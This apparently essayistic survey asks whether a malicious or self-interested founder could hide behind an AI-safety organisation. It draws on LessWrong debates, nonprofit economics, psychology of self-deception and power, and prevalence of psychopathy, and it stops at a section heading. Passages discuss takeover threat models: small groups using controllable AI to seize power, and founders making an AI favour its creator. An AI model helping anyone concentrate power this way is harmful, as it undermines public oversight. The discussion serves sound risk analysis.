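# Could a malicious founder hide behind an AI-safety charity? The "Dr Evil" hypothesis

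## The question and the possible explanations of a founder's conduct

The "Dr Evil" hypothesis is the suggestion that a selfish or malicious person could found an AI-safety organisation, pass for an altruist, and use its money, staff or technology for private ends. An AI-safety organisation is any body whose stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Some do research as charities, some test the models that companies build, and some campaign for laws. Others, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, develop powerful AI themselves and give safety as part of their mission. (A puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, about a Dr. Evil who learns that he may be a copy of himself, shares the name and nothing else.)

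Many of these bodies are charities, so they are subject to the nondistribution constraint, which bars them from paying their surplus to the people who control them. This stops a founder from drawing profits, but it does little to limit salary, status or influence, and nothing to limit what someone might do with a powerful technology. Control rights, which are the legal powers to appoint and remove directors, dismiss executives and change the organisation's purpose, matter more for limiting how the technology is used.

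A dishonest founder of an ordinary charity can waste or steal donations. The stakes would be far higher if one group could come to control a very powerful AI, and much of the early worry about founders' motives assumes that this is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI or SI), a research charity, in 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In a 2008 book chapter, he described a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. This assumes that the first AI to cross the threshold can wipe out humanity if it is hostile, and can stop any later hostile AI if it is friendly. Even a short lead could be enough. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before a rival, reaches nanotechnology six hours before it,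 and uses those six hours to disable the rival's research.

In another chapter of the same book, Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone destroys the Earth it will probably be by mistake, because corporations, governments and reckless scientists all need a world in which to enjoy their profits or their tenure. Chris Hallquist, a contributor to the rationality blog LessWrong, quoted both passages in *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose* (2012). He agreed, but pointed out that an act can do enormous harm without ending the world, and that someone who would never choose extinction might still try to rule.

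How much a founder's motives matter therefore depends on how likely one project is to gain a runaway lead. If several projects stay roughly level, a bad founder at one of them has rivals to contend with, and the problem looks much more like that of an ordinary crooked charity or company. People who worked on the question disagreed about how likely a runaway lead is. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, opened a series on strategy in March 2012 with *AI Risk and Opportunity*. In the comments, a researcher recalled how colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had rated the steps of the argument, such as AI arriving this century or, if it did, taking off abruptly. They put the probability of each step somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent.

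### How the question arose in 2010

In August 2010 a German commenter on LessWrong called XiXiDu published *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*. XiXiDu could follow many of the Institute's arguments but could not tell whether they rested on solid evidence, and called the whole structure "a castle in the air". No third party had examined the claims and there was no peer review, yet people gave considerable sums. XiXiDu also asked why, if the danger was so great, Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Marvin Minsky were not using all their influence to warn of it.

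Yudkowsky replied by pointing to long written debates that XiXiDu had not yet read, and remarked that scientists would gain no prestige from reviewing such arguments. One donor, who had covered more than 3 per cent of that year's operating costs, thought the Institute would very likely fail but gave anyway because nobody else seemed to be working on the problem. Up to this point the dispute was about whether the Institute was right, and it could be explained without supposing that anyone was lying.

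Motives came into it in December, in the comments under *Best career models for doing research?*, a post in which Kaj Sotala asked whether to do research inside or outside a university. The conversation had wandered to a post that Yudkowsky had deleted that summer, and so to what the Institute might be keeping from its supporters. One participant had received private assurances that the Institute would go to great lengths to avoid doing "nasty things", and believed them. Others found this absurd. The usual way for programmers to show that they will not run off with the results, one objected, is to publish the source code. (The reply was that publishing the code of a nearly finished superhuman AI would let the hastiest reader launch it.)

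XiXiDu then argued that Yudkowsky's claim to be working for humanity's benefit did not make it true, because XiXiDu would write the same thing, along with many articles and papers to the same effect, "if I wanted to shape the future to my liking". The question grew from this argument, which was closer to a point about evidence than to the accusation it has often been taken for. XiXiDu said in the same discussion that he did not believe the Institute planned deliberate harm. He thought Yudkowsky and the Institute "probably honest", though his gut feeling was sceptical, and he wanted outside supervision of anyone in so powerful a position.

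The logic is easy to put in numbers. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another, and it tells a reader how far to move:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that one founder in a hundred is malicious. This is the base rate, meaning how common something is in a comparable group before anyone looks at the individual, and it gives odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that 95 per cent of malicious founders and 95 per cent of sincere ones would publish altruistic papers. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds after reading the papers are still 1 to 99. If XiXiDu's argument works, it removes the reassurance that the papers seemed to give, but it is not evidence of malice. Someone who becomes more suspicious than they were before the argument has made a mistake, unless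 the papers were their only reason for trusting the founder.

It also does not show that the ratio is exactly 1 for everything a founder does. Commenters soon looked for conduct that is harder for a pretender to copy, such as turning down an equally pleasant job for the sake of the cause.

Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, went on criticising the Institute for about four years. In *Breaking the vicious cycle* (2014) he wrote that the fight was damaging his health and that he had never deliberately lied or misrepresented anyone, and he offered to put statements endorsed by MIRI at the top of his posts. He deleted a page of Yudkowsky quotations and a post about Yudkowsky's personality, and apologised for both. Yudkowsky replied that Kruel had carried on a one-sided vendetta. He offered to start afresh if Kruel added a notice describing Yudkowsky as "a decent and honest person with no ill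 intent", or to stop mentioning Kruel if Kruel withdrew from the subject. Kruel removed or edited many more posts and asked not to be described as evil or as a deliberate liar. Each man was asking the other to accept his word about his own motives. The apology does not settle any question about the Institute, but the dispute shows how quickly an argument about what a person *could* be hiding can become a campaign against that person.

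### Five explanations

"Is the founder good or bad?" is too coarse a question, because at least five different explanations can lie behind the same public record.

Malice is the explanation that gives the "Dr Evil" hypothesis its name. A malicious founder knowingly presents private aims as public ones and also wants or accepts serious harm to others. Nobody in the 2010 discussions produced evidence that this was true of anyone at the Singularity Institute.

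Deliberate self-interest involves the same deception but no wish to hurt anyone. The founder wants money, status or enjoyable work. On LessWrong, a commenter called NihilCredo described the version that he and XiXiDu had been considering as "a cunning plot to create his dream job". In that version, Yudkowsky really does love writing about rationality and theorising about AI, and his only deception is to exaggerate the danger. Pay alone would have been a weak motive. According to an interview record from the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, out of his organisation's total expenses of around $500,000. It is harder to estimate how much a job is worth to someone who would gladly do it for less.

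A self-deceived founder believes in the stated purpose but makes choices that serve private interests. One commenter in the December thread thought it better to use "a kind of doublethink" and actually mean it than to scheme as XiXiDu's founder does. The commenter quoted the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, who wrote in his essay *Discriminating Nepotism* that a selfish person does well in a world where everyone else has learned to be altruistic. Hamilton added that the hypocrisy is "even more convincing if we don't admit it even in our thoughts", and that on our deathbeds we might change our wills back in favour of our own kin. The deathbed matters here because nobody can retaliate against a selfish act made then.

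A founder may also start out sincere, deceiving no one, and change after gaining power. Finally, a founder may remain sincere throughout. A sincere founder's main motive is the stated public purpose, whether or not the founder's views are correct.

| Explanation | While little is at stake | Once the founder has power |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Conduct close to a sincere founder's, since exposure would end the plan; a quiet interest in control rights | Uses the organisation or its technology against others |
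| Deliberate self-interest | Real effort, mostly on the pleasant work; public claims that run ahead of private beliefs | Keeps the gains, and harms others where that pays |
| Self-deception | Honest statements; close calls that keep falling the founder's way | Takes private advantages and gives public-spirited reasons for them, sincerely |
| Sincerity later changed by power | The same as lasting sincerity | Makes exceptions for self and allies; resists limits that once seemed sensible |
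| Lasting sincerity | Accepts real costs; errors fall in both directions | Keeps earlier promises, including promises to give up control; may still do great harm by mistake |

Real people will not fit neatly into just one of these explanations. Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the Institute, argued in the comments under *Best career models for doing research?* that almost nobody would accept certain and serious harm for a small chance of helping distant strangers, but that people who are caught up in the good they might do come to think of themselves as moved mainly by altruism. He advised against exaggerating one's own devotion, for fear of deceiving oneself and others. On this view, some self-deception is normal in anyone who works for a cause, and a donor needs to know how much of it there is and which decisions it affects.

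The entries in the middle column are hard to tell apart, for reasons that differ from row to row. The malicious founder deliberately imitates a sincere one, because while the organisation is small there is little worth stealing and much to lose by exposure. An outsider could tell the two apart only by a costly signal, an act that would require a pretender to give up more than the pretence is worth, and the bigger the eventual prize, the more a patient pretender will give up. The self-deceived founder isn't imitating anyone and would pass any test of honest belief, because the belief is honest. The trouble shows only in a pattern of decisions, which an outsider may need years to see.

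A founder may be sincere and remain so, or may be sincere only until power corrupts them. Both explanations imply the same beliefs and the same record until the founder gains power, so no study of the founder's past, however thorough, can tell them apart.

NihilCredo pointed out that the more unconscious a self-deceived founder's bias is, and the harder it is to spot, the closer it comes to an honest mistake and the less blame the founder deserves. That seems right as a judgement of character, but it offers little comfort to a donor, since the money goes to the same place either way.

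### Harm "halfway on purpose"

Hallquist's post links self-deception to the effect of power. He observes that most villains in history, including Hitler, saw themselves as heroes, so a sincere belief that one is doing right is no guarantee of good conduct. His explanation is that evolution would not favour kind impulses for their own sake. It would favour conditional rules that produce ruthless behaviour only where it benefits the person, which it seldom does in ordinary life because others punish it. Most soldiers who committed atrocities had seemed normal before the war and, if asked, would probably have sworn that they could never do such things. Knowing about such a rule in oneself would bring no advantage until it applied, so a person can carry one for a lifetime without suspecting it.

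Applied to AI, this means that the person to fear is someone who selfishly exploits a first-mover position but believes throughout that humanity benefits, which is what "halfway on purpose" means. A founder's earlier good intentions give no assurance, because the founder formed them before having any chance to get away with anything. Hallquist included himself, writing that he did not want to find out what he would do with unlimited power. He was not much worried about the Singularity Institute, since he thought it highly unlikely to succeed and expected a company like IBM or Google, or the US Department of Defense, to do so first. But he called the Institute's plan to build such an AI "absolutely crazy" as a strategy, and doubted that training the programmers in rationality was anywhere near a sufficient safeguard.

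Some replies disputed the ranking of dangers. One commenter pointed out that a group that managed to steer a superhuman AI toward its own benefit would already have solved the hard part, getting such an AI to do what anyone wants. The greater danger is a group that wrongly thinks it has solved this problem and dies along with everyone else. This is a good reason to rank accident above selfishness as a cause of extinction, but it is a much weaker answer to Hallquist, who was asking what happens if the technical problem *is* solved.

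Another commenter said that he had left out the counterexamples. Countries like the United States have few corrupt politicians, philanthropists are too boring to remember, and a fair number of the people in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments refused to go on. Power might also corrupt less when it goes to a committee, or to people who weren't selected for wanting it. The reply was that politicians behave tolerably under a system that rewards them for it, while people who set out to build an all-powerful AI have selected themselves. I find the reply stronger than the objection. But if incentives keep politicians fairly honest, they might do the same for a founder, as long as the founder never escapes them.

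The most practical reply was to fix the AI's goals early, while the founder is still an ordinary person with ordinary checks, so that by the time power could corrupt anyone it is too late to change them. The commenter who proposed this acknowledged a flaw in the plan, since somebody coding such an AI alone already holds great power by proxy. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Muehlhauser had listed the altruism of a future development team among the open questions. One commenter there suggested normalising altruism in the field or making it pay. Another expected most humans to become "abhorrent creatures" if they had unlimited power and a genie.

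Hallquist's argument is of limited use in judging a particular founder. If the hidden rule is nearly universal, as he says, then one founder is as likely to have it as another, and the likelihood ratio is again 1. The argument gives no reason to prefer a founder who seems humble to one who seems vain, but it does give a reason to refuse both of them unchecked power.

### Research on self-deception and power

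Hamilton's remark has since become a theory with some experimental support. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A conscious liar has to keep two versions of events in mind, suppress the true one and stay calm, and each of these efforts can give the liar away. A person who believes the false version avoids these risks, and can expect a milder punishment if the truth comes out.

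*Deception and Self-Deception* (Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, 2019) tested part of the theory. Participants took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those participants became more confident about their results before they had met anyone they needed to convince, and higher confidence made people more persuasive. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign the sides at random, and reported that debaters' beliefs moved toward the side they had drawn.

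A founder who must persuade donors, year after year, that a danger is grave and that this organisation can reduce it is under similar pressure for far longer, as is a persistent critic. Still, these experiments support only the milder part of the story, that people come to believe what they have an incentive to argue. They do not show anyone hiding a selfish plan until the right moment, which Hamilton's deathbed will and Hallquist's conditional rule both require. The theory also has a weakness. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled many studies in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* and found that people correctly tell lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. If liars are so hard to catch, they have little need to fool themselves first. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that laboratory lies are trivial and told between strangers who cannot ask questions.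 Either way, a founder's apparent earnestness in a meeting is poor evidence of the founder's motives.

The evidence that power changes conduct is more uneven, and Hallquist cited two of the least suitable studies. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, supposedly because the role took them over. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and what results they hoped for. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran their own prison study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. Milgram's best-known experiment, in which 26 of 40 people gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum level, tested obedience to authority,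 so it is more relevant to a founder's staff than to the founder.

Laboratory psychologists have usually made people *feel* powerful, for instance by asking them to recall a time when they had power over someone. In one well-known experiment, people who had done this were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else. The experimenters took this as a sign that power weakens attention to other points of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the test at some twenty universities for *Many Labs 3* and found no effect. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) also failed to replicate the reported effects of "power posing" on hormones and risk-taking, although their 200 participants said they felt more powerful when they held expansive postures.

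Experiments that give people real power over others' money are more relevant to a founder. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders divide payments between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders took more in this way when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second study, the researchers measured the honesty of 240 participants and then followed them over repeated rounds. Honest participants made fewer selfish decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the rounds went on.

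The sums were small and the leaders were playing a game, so we can't infer from this what a person would do with a superhuman AI. The leaders also knew what they were taking, which fits a sincere person changed by power better than it fits harm done partly on purpose. The effect may also differ between people. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power went with more selfish behaviour among people who cared little about being moral, and with less among people who cared a great deal. The two results suggest different answers about whether good character lasts. If Bendahan and colleagues are closer to the truth, a donor who is convinced that a founder is honest has learned mainly how that founder will behave at first.

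## What a selfish or malicious founder would gain

Someone who wants only money would normally start a company, because a company's founder can own shares, sell them, draw dividends and attract investors who want only a return. A charity's founder gets a salary, and in the United States the charity has to disclose the pay of its senior people in a public annual filing. Anyone proposing the "Dr Evil" hypothesis therefore has to explain why a founder with private aims would choose a charity, which pays worse.

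One possible reason is that the Singularity Institute had no product in 2010 whose sales could have repaid an investor, whereas donors will pay for research that may never earn anything.

A charity also gets labour cheaply. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) cites figures showing that volunteers supply nearly 40 per cent of the labour in American nonprofits. Paid staff may also accept less. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) argues that a sense of purpose can motivate employees and take the place of pay in shares. The Institute hoped its mission would attract people whom a hedge fund would have had to pay a great deal. According to 80,000 Hours' *High impact interview 1* (2012), its ideal research team was "9 young John Conways" (after the Princeton mathematician) plus Yudkowsky, with recruits of the calibre of Mathematical Olympiad gold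 medallists. The interview added that most such people did not realise that "save the world" was a career option.

The founder would also gain reputation and the access that comes with it. Officials listen more readily to a group with nothing to sell, and a laboratory may show an outside evaluator a model that it would never show a competitor. A founder whose real interest is the technology could value this access more than the salary.

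The same idealistic staff are also the main drawback for the founder, because people who took a pay cut for a mission are likely to object when the founder departs from it. Hwang and Lund think that employees can hold a nonprofit to its purpose roughly as shareholders hold a company to profit, but only if the purpose is clear and specific. "Reducing the dangers of advanced AI" is so broad and vague that a founder can defend almost any project under that heading, including building dangerous AI before anyone else does.

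A nonprofit also has no shareholders, which helps a founder who cares more about control than cash. In a company, large shareholders and the threat of a takeover discipline the managers. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, points out that a nonprofit's managers answer only to a board, which rarely answers to anyone outside. His main prediction was that nonprofits would drift into serving their own workers, like a cooperative, and he expected nothing sinister.

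### Why donors trust a charity

The standard explanation of why people give to charities is "contract failure", which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published in 1980. A customer who can judge what a firm delivers can punish a cheat by going elsewhere. But someone who pays for food to reach strangers abroad can't tell whether it arrived, so a seller who kept the money would probably get away with it. A charity's nondistribution constraint bars the people in charge from taking home what they save. This removes much of their motive to cheat, so donors who can't check quality prefer a charity.

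AI-safety research is extremely hard for donors to judge. In a 2011 conversation with the Singularity Institute, GiveWell's interviewer agreed that a hostile AI could threaten humanity's existence but doubted that the Institute's work would help. The interviewer gave these doubts little weight, citing a lack of knowledge about AI research, and looked instead at how better-informed people behaved. Most of them seemed to ignore the Institute's arguments or disagree with them. An ordinary donor had little hope of judging the work better than a professional charity evaluator who had to rely on other people's reactions.

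Hansmann also applied the theory to paying customers, such as parents choosing a college. Ira Ellman objected in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* that donors and customers have different problems, and that contract failure explains only the problem donors have. His objection does not undermine the theory for a charity funded by donations.

Glaeser and Shleifer turned the idea into a model, and it bears on the "Dr Evil" hypothesis because they wanted to know when even a "completely self-interested" founder would choose to run a nonprofit. The founder first picks the legal form, then sells a product, and only afterwards decides how good to make it. No court can enforce the quality. In a company the founder keeps the surplus as cash. In a charity the founder can enjoy it only as perquisites, such as better offices or shorter days, and each dollar of these is worth some fraction *d*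 of a dollar in cash. Cutting quality also costs the founder an amount *b* per unit, in reputation or in conscience. If *c*′(*q*) is the cost of the last unit of quality, the founder chooses quality so that:

company: *c*′(*q*) = *b*

charity: *c*′(*q*) = *b*/*d*

Because *d* is less than 1, the charity's founder stops cutting sooner. Buyers foresee this and pay the charity more.

An example with invented numbers shows how the selfish founder can come out ahead. Let full quality be 10 units. Buyers will pay 100 for full quality and 10 less for each unit they expect to be missing. Producing *q* units of quality costs *q*²/2. Let *b* be 4 and *d* be one half.

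| | Company | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality the founder chooses | 4 | 8 |
| Price buyers will pay | 40 | 80 |
| Cost of production | 8 | 32 |
| Surplus | 32 | 48 |
| Worth of the surplus to the founder | 32 | 24 |
| Loss of reputation or peace of mind | 24 | 8 |
| Founder's net gain | 8 | 16 |

The founder gets only half the benefit of each surplus dollar and still does twice as well, because buyers pay for the restraint. The result depends on how much money is involved. If buyers would pay 140 for full quality, the founder gets 48 from a company and 36 from a nonprofit, because the surplus is now too large to spend on perks such as pleasant offices. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that nonprofits will appear where profits are modest and, above all, where the organisation needs donations to survive. This fits the history of AI fairly well. OpenAI began as a charity, when nobody knew whether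 its research would earn anything, and changed its structure once the sums became enormous.

In the model, a gift also does more to raise quality at a charity than at a company. A company's owner can always use another dollar, so a gift doesn't change the temptation to cut quality. A charity's founder benefits through perquisites, which lose their appeal sooner than cash. As the charity grows richer, the founder gains less from each extra dollar saved at the donors' expense, so quality rises.

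### What the nondistribution constraint leaves open

All this depends on *d* being less than 1, which means the founder wants cash more than anything the charity's budget can buy. That is a safe assumption about a founder who wants personal luxuries, but a poor one about a founder who wants to direct a laboratory, be consulted by ministers or control the future. For the second kind of founder, a dollar spent inside the organisation is worth as much as a dollar in hand. If *d* is 1 in the example, the charity's founder chooses a quality of 4, as the company's founder does.

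But donors do not know this, so they expect the usual 8 units from a charity and pay 80. The founder spends 8 on production and has 72 left for private purposes. After a loss of 24 in reputation or conscience, the net gain is 48, six times what an openly commercial founder would get. Glaeser and Shleifer exclude this case by assuming that buyers guess quality correctly. That assumption is reasonable for charities as a group, because the public learns how they usually behave, but it does not hold for one unusual founder whose aims nobody knows.

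*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, also argues that nonprofits have their own motive to cheat. Managers who cannot take profits may still want an easy life, and poor work takes less effort than good work. The legal form doesn't signal trustworthiness either, since an untrustworthy provider can adopt it at no greater cost than an honest one. The evidence on quality is mixed. Glaeser and Shleifer cite research in which for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, than nonprofit homes did, but they also admit that some comparisons of hospitals found no difference.

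The constraint therefore stops a founder from directly turning donations into personal wealth. A founder may not pay dividends, sell the organisation and keep the proceeds, or take the reserves, and doing so is an offence that accounts can reveal. They can still gain reasonable pay, status, influence and the "dream job" that NihilCredo described. They could also gain control of a powerful AI, and even a full audit could find nothing wrong, because the money spent building it would go to the charity's declared purpose.

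### Warnings as a way to raise money or win rules

A more common accusation against AI-safety organisations is that they exaggerate the danger because fear brings in money. It was already familiar on LessWrong in 2009. In the comments under *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, somebody asked why most academic experts did not accept Yudkowsky's main claims. A commenter called timtyler said there was an "obvious explanation" for the scale of the risk that the Institute described: the risk was part of its funding pitch, and it wanted to create an atmosphere of fear. He saw the same thing in global warming, where he thought many of the people giving the warnings also received the grants.

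Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, answered that the overlap proves nothing, because it would exist whether or not the warning was honest. Serious people who believe in a large danger will work on it, and whoever leads such a group will benefit from its funding. Vassar also asked how many people were getting rich, or even "getting middle class", from worrying about AI. Timtyler replied that some sellers of doom do get by, and that machine intelligence was "only barely on the radar" but might not stay that way. He granted that some of them might sincerely want to save the world, but argued that they too had a motive to convince others it was in danger, since they could not save it otherwise.

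Vassar's first point still holds. The second is weaker now, because it depended on the sums being tiny. In the 2010 threads, another defender of the Institute made the same case, arguing that the story was hopeless as a money-making scheme because it invited ridicule and nobody was frightened by a quick death in fifty years' time. That was a fair reply for a charity with a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars. It doesn't work for companies that warn of catastrophe while raising billions, which is why Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) listed possible hypocrisy as a big question for Anthropic. Even so, investors mostly pay for products and growth, and it isn't obvious that telling them the product may be uncontrollable is the best way to raise money from them.

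The accusation against the large developers has shifted from donations to rules. "Regulatory capture" means bending regulation to serve the businesses under it, often by keeping competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", as The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sided with the company, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

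Sacks explained his reasoning more fully after Amodei proposed federal rules on 30 November 2026. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the plan would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or release. Sacks objected that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", which would crush the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $20 million compliance programme would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but twice the entire revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) had made much the same point in July, noting that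 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require.

The usual reply from safety advocates, according to VandeHei and Allen, is that small models are dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Another reply is that the companies have asked for things that hurt them. In September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described this as putting safety before growth even at a cost. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by six weeks, though no law required it to. And if the campaign's aim was to win rules, it had produced no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

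A cynic can answer most of this, because a pause that binds everybody also preserves the ranking, which suits whoever is in front. The details of a rule are better evidence of a company's motives than the speeches for it. Audits and paperwork are hardest on small firms, so a big company that wants them applied to everyone may be protecting itself. The 60-to-90-day wait, by contrast, is hardest on the few developers that use each model to build the next one. An exemption for small developers would remove much of Sacks's objection, but his case would be much stronger if a laboratory fought such an exemption.

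Whether a law entrenches large companies does not depend on its backers' motives. Honestly frightened people can back a law that does so, and a greedy company can lobby for a law that the public needs. Officials deciding on the rule can assess its effects without settling whether Amodei is sincere.

### Whether a selfish creator needs to favour himself

Salaries and favourable rules are small gains compared with the AI itself. One commenter in the LessWrong debate about the Institute argued that a selfish founder would still gain little by making the AI favour its creator. If an AI made everyone fantastically well off, its creator would be too. A hidden clause giving the creator special treatment would add little, and somebody might discover it or it might introduce a bug. On this argument, a purely selfish person would build the fair version.

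The argument is easier to test when written out. Call the value to the creator of a fair AI *F*, and of an AI that favours the creator *S*. Let *p* be the added risk that favouring oneself ruins everything, and count ruin as zero. Favouring oneself pays only if:

*p* < 1 − *F*/*S*

If the fair outcome is worth 100 to the creator and the selfish one 101, an added risk of 1 per cent is enough to deter the creator from pursuing the selfish one. Numbers like these are plausible for a person who wants comfort, health and a long life, because one person can use only a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources.

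Some desires do not shrink in this way when everyone is rich. Someone who wants to be obeyed needs other people to be subordinate, and a cruel person needs victims, whom a fair AI would protect. Such a founder might value the fair outcome at 20 and the selfish one at 100, and would then gain on average from the gamble at any added risk below 80 per cent. The AI might be able to supply convincing imitations of subjects or victims, which would satisfy some people but hardly anyone who takes pleasure in knowing that the submission is real.

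A third kind of founder, probably more common than the sadist, wishes nobody harm and has no great interest in luxury, but is convinced that the future should follow certain ideals. Even with abundance, two people with different ideals cannot both have the final say. XiXiDu originally wrote about wanting to shape the future "to my liking", and even a very generous person could want that.

The commenter's estimate of *p* also reflects how people on LessWrong imagined AI in 2010. They pictured a programmer writing an AI's permanent goals once, in code that nobody could later repair, so any additional term was a hazard. Developers now train models to follow instructions, which they can change quickly, so making an AI favour the person in charge may take only an order. If *p* is close to zero, even the selfish founder's extra 1 per cent is worth having. The argument is therefore fairly good when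 applied to a greedy founder, provided that tampering stays dangerous, but weak when applied to a malicious or zealous one.

### Dr Evil, Dr Amoral and small groups with powerful AI

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought in 2015 that this worry was misplaced. OpenAI had just launched with a promise to share its work openly, and the journalist Steven Levy had asked its founders whether that would help a "Dr. Evil" who picked up the technology. Levy was asking about an outsider, not the founders themselves. Sam Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs together would stop the occasional bad actor. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander wrote that the right response to Dr. Evil using a superintelligent AI would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because anyone having usable control over such an AI would be a far better outcome than he expected.

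He preferred to picture a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't worry about safety and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests saves years. The result is an AI with no concern for human beings, whatever its maker intended. One of Hallquist's critics had raised the same objection three years earlier. It matters to donors because looking for hidden malice leaves them less time to ask whether a sincere organisation is careful.

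Alexander himself noted an exception to his argument. If an AI could outgrow the US military in a very short time "while still remaining well-behaved", he wrote, "then we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". So the better an AI can be controlled, the more the character of the person controlling it matters. Even this possibility did not worry Alexander much. He wondered whether Larry Page of Google would be a worse ruler than some of the world's existing rulers, though on the whole he preferred constitutional government.

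Recent writers have been more worried. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats an AI-assisted seizure of power as one of several ways power could become concentrated, and says those who might attempt it include company insiders and sitting politicians. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk, whereas highly capable AI systems might let a small group do without them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) considers a gradual consolidation of power probably more plausible than a coup. These papers discuss what could happen, and none describes a founder who has tried it.

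They also apply very unevenly to AI-safety organisations. A campaign group or small research charity has no such systems, so a selfish founder there can gain only pay, pleasant work, reputation and influence. The founder of a leading developer might one day be able to gain far more. Colleagues who would refuse to go along are the main obstacle to using an idealistic organisation for private ends, and that founder would also face fewer of them, because an AI that can do their work can replace them.

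## How common deceptive founders are likely to be

Knowing what a deceptive founder could gain does not tell a donor how often such founders turn up. For that the donor needs a base rate, and nobody has measured one for AI-safety organisations. A questionnaire would reach only the founders who agreed to fill it in, and a deceptive founder would lie. Even a perfect test would settle less than one might hope. If a psychologist with an infallible method examined 50 founders and found no deceiver, the true rate could still be close to 6 per cent. (When *n* checks turn up nothing, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 divided by *n*.)

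The starting probability therefore has to come from groups that only loosely resemble founders: the general public, people who lead organisations, and people who steal from charities.

### Psychopathy and narcissism in the general population

Psychologists have measured the prevalence of psychopathy more often than that of any other trait relevant here. Psychopathy is marked by a lack of remorse and empathy, a readiness to manipulate others, and often impulsive or criminal behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults, excluding prisoners and patients, and estimated the prevalence at 4.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 7.9 per cent). Estimates from single samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent.

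Much of that spread comes from how studies measure psychopathy. In the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a trained assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items, with 30 points out of 40 as the usual threshold. Studies that used the checklist or its short version gave 1.2 per cent, while those that used other methods, mostly self-report questionnaires, gave 5.4 per cent. Neither figure applies well to founders. Robert Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and it gives points for juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, which few successful founders have on their record. The questionnaires rely on honest answers, and psychopathic people are prone to lying.

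The rate also depends on the sample. Sanz-García and colleagues found rates of 1.9 per cent in community samples, 8.1 per cent among university students and 12.9 per cent in workplaces. The workplace figure is weak evidence about founders because it comes from only 668 people: a group of American managers and executives, members of an Australian organisation for purchasing professionals, and the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of them in junior jobs.

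Estimates of how common narcissism is, meaning an inflated sense of one's own importance together with a need for admiration, are no more consistent. Timothy Trull and colleagues (2010) used a survey of 43,093 American adults to count those with at least five of nine listed symptoms. They found that 6.2 per cent had the disorder if at least one symptom had to cause trouble at work or with other people, but only 1 per cent did if every symptom had to cause distress or trouble. Neither rule would count a founder whose narcissism caused no distress or trouble.

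### Leaders and people who work for charities

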